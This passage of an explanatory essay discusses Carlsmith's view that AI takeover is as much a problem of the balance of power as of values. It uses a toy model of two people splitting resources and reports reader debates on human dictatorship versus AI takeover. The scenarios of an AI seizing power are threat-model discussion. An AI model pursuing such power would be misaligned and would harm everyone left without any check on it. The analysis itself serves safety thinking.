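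Another reader replied that we don't know what people would do with such power, because past conquerors needed soldiers, workers and allies, and nobody has ever had unchecked power. This reader thought Hitler might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity if he could have replaced anyone he liked with an AI. The first reader answered that people mostly want things from other people, whether love or fear, and that simulations wouldn't satisfy them. The second expected AI companions to be just as satisfying, and added that a ruler who wants everyone to cower is not reassuring.

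They also disagreed about how much survival would be worth under a tyrant. The first reader thought survival made an enormous difference, because living people might one day escape or reform his rule. This argument is strong if his power can weaken or end with his death, but much weaker if technology lets him live indefinitely and prevent any challenge.

The second reader doubted that a ruler's wants would ever run out. People two hundred years ago would have laughed at calling air conditioning a basic need, and a billionaire may now see staff to clean his mansion as one. The reader suggested that people value wealth roughly logarithmically, so more always helps a little. Agnes's fading wants work this way, which is why she keeps 99 per cent of everything although she barely notices most of it.

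Whether a human dictator would be better than an AI that seized power is quite uncertain, because the AI's values are uncertain and the human's depend on who wins. Someone who thinks the human would be slightly better still has strong reason to prevent both kinds of takeover.

### A problem of power more than of values

Carlsmith suggests that it is frightening to imagine an AI becoming dictator of the universe and rearranging all its matter, but also frightening to imagine almost any person doing so. He concludes that the problem begins to look more like one of the balance of power than one of values. People have never had a shared set of values to build society on, and have relied partly on checks and incentives instead.

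The model supports his view. If Agnes and Ben each control half of the million units, Ben has 500,000 regardless of what Agnes values. As long as she can't take his half, Ben no longer needs to know whether her wants fade or whether she has an ideal.

People whose wants fade would probably also be more willing to accept such a balance. Suppose Agnes and Ben both have fading wants and could toss a coin for the whole million units. To each of them, the toss would be worth about as much as both having 99,000 units for certain, so they would much rather split the million equally. If their wants never faded, the toss and the split would be equally good on average. The same is nearly true if each has an ideal that the other thinks worthless. So the people who would leave the least for others also have the least to lose by gambling on absolute power.

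A balance of power protects only people who have some power. If Agnes and Ben hold all of it between them, a third person still depends on their kindness. Carlsmith also warns that the change of perspective isn't much comfort, because AI might overturn existing balances of power.

Having many powerful agents also doesn't make it likely that one of them will share our values. Carlsmith compares this to throwing more darts at a tiny target without aiming better. If small differences in values are ruinous, a thousand poorly aligned systems may help us no more than one would. But if they aren't, decent agents with a modest share of power could protect a great deal.

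Values therefore still matter when power is balanced, but the requirements are weaker. Agnes has to be willing to leave Ben's half alone, and enough other people have to be willing to stop her if she isn't. She doesn't have to want what Ben wants or agree with him about the best possible universe.
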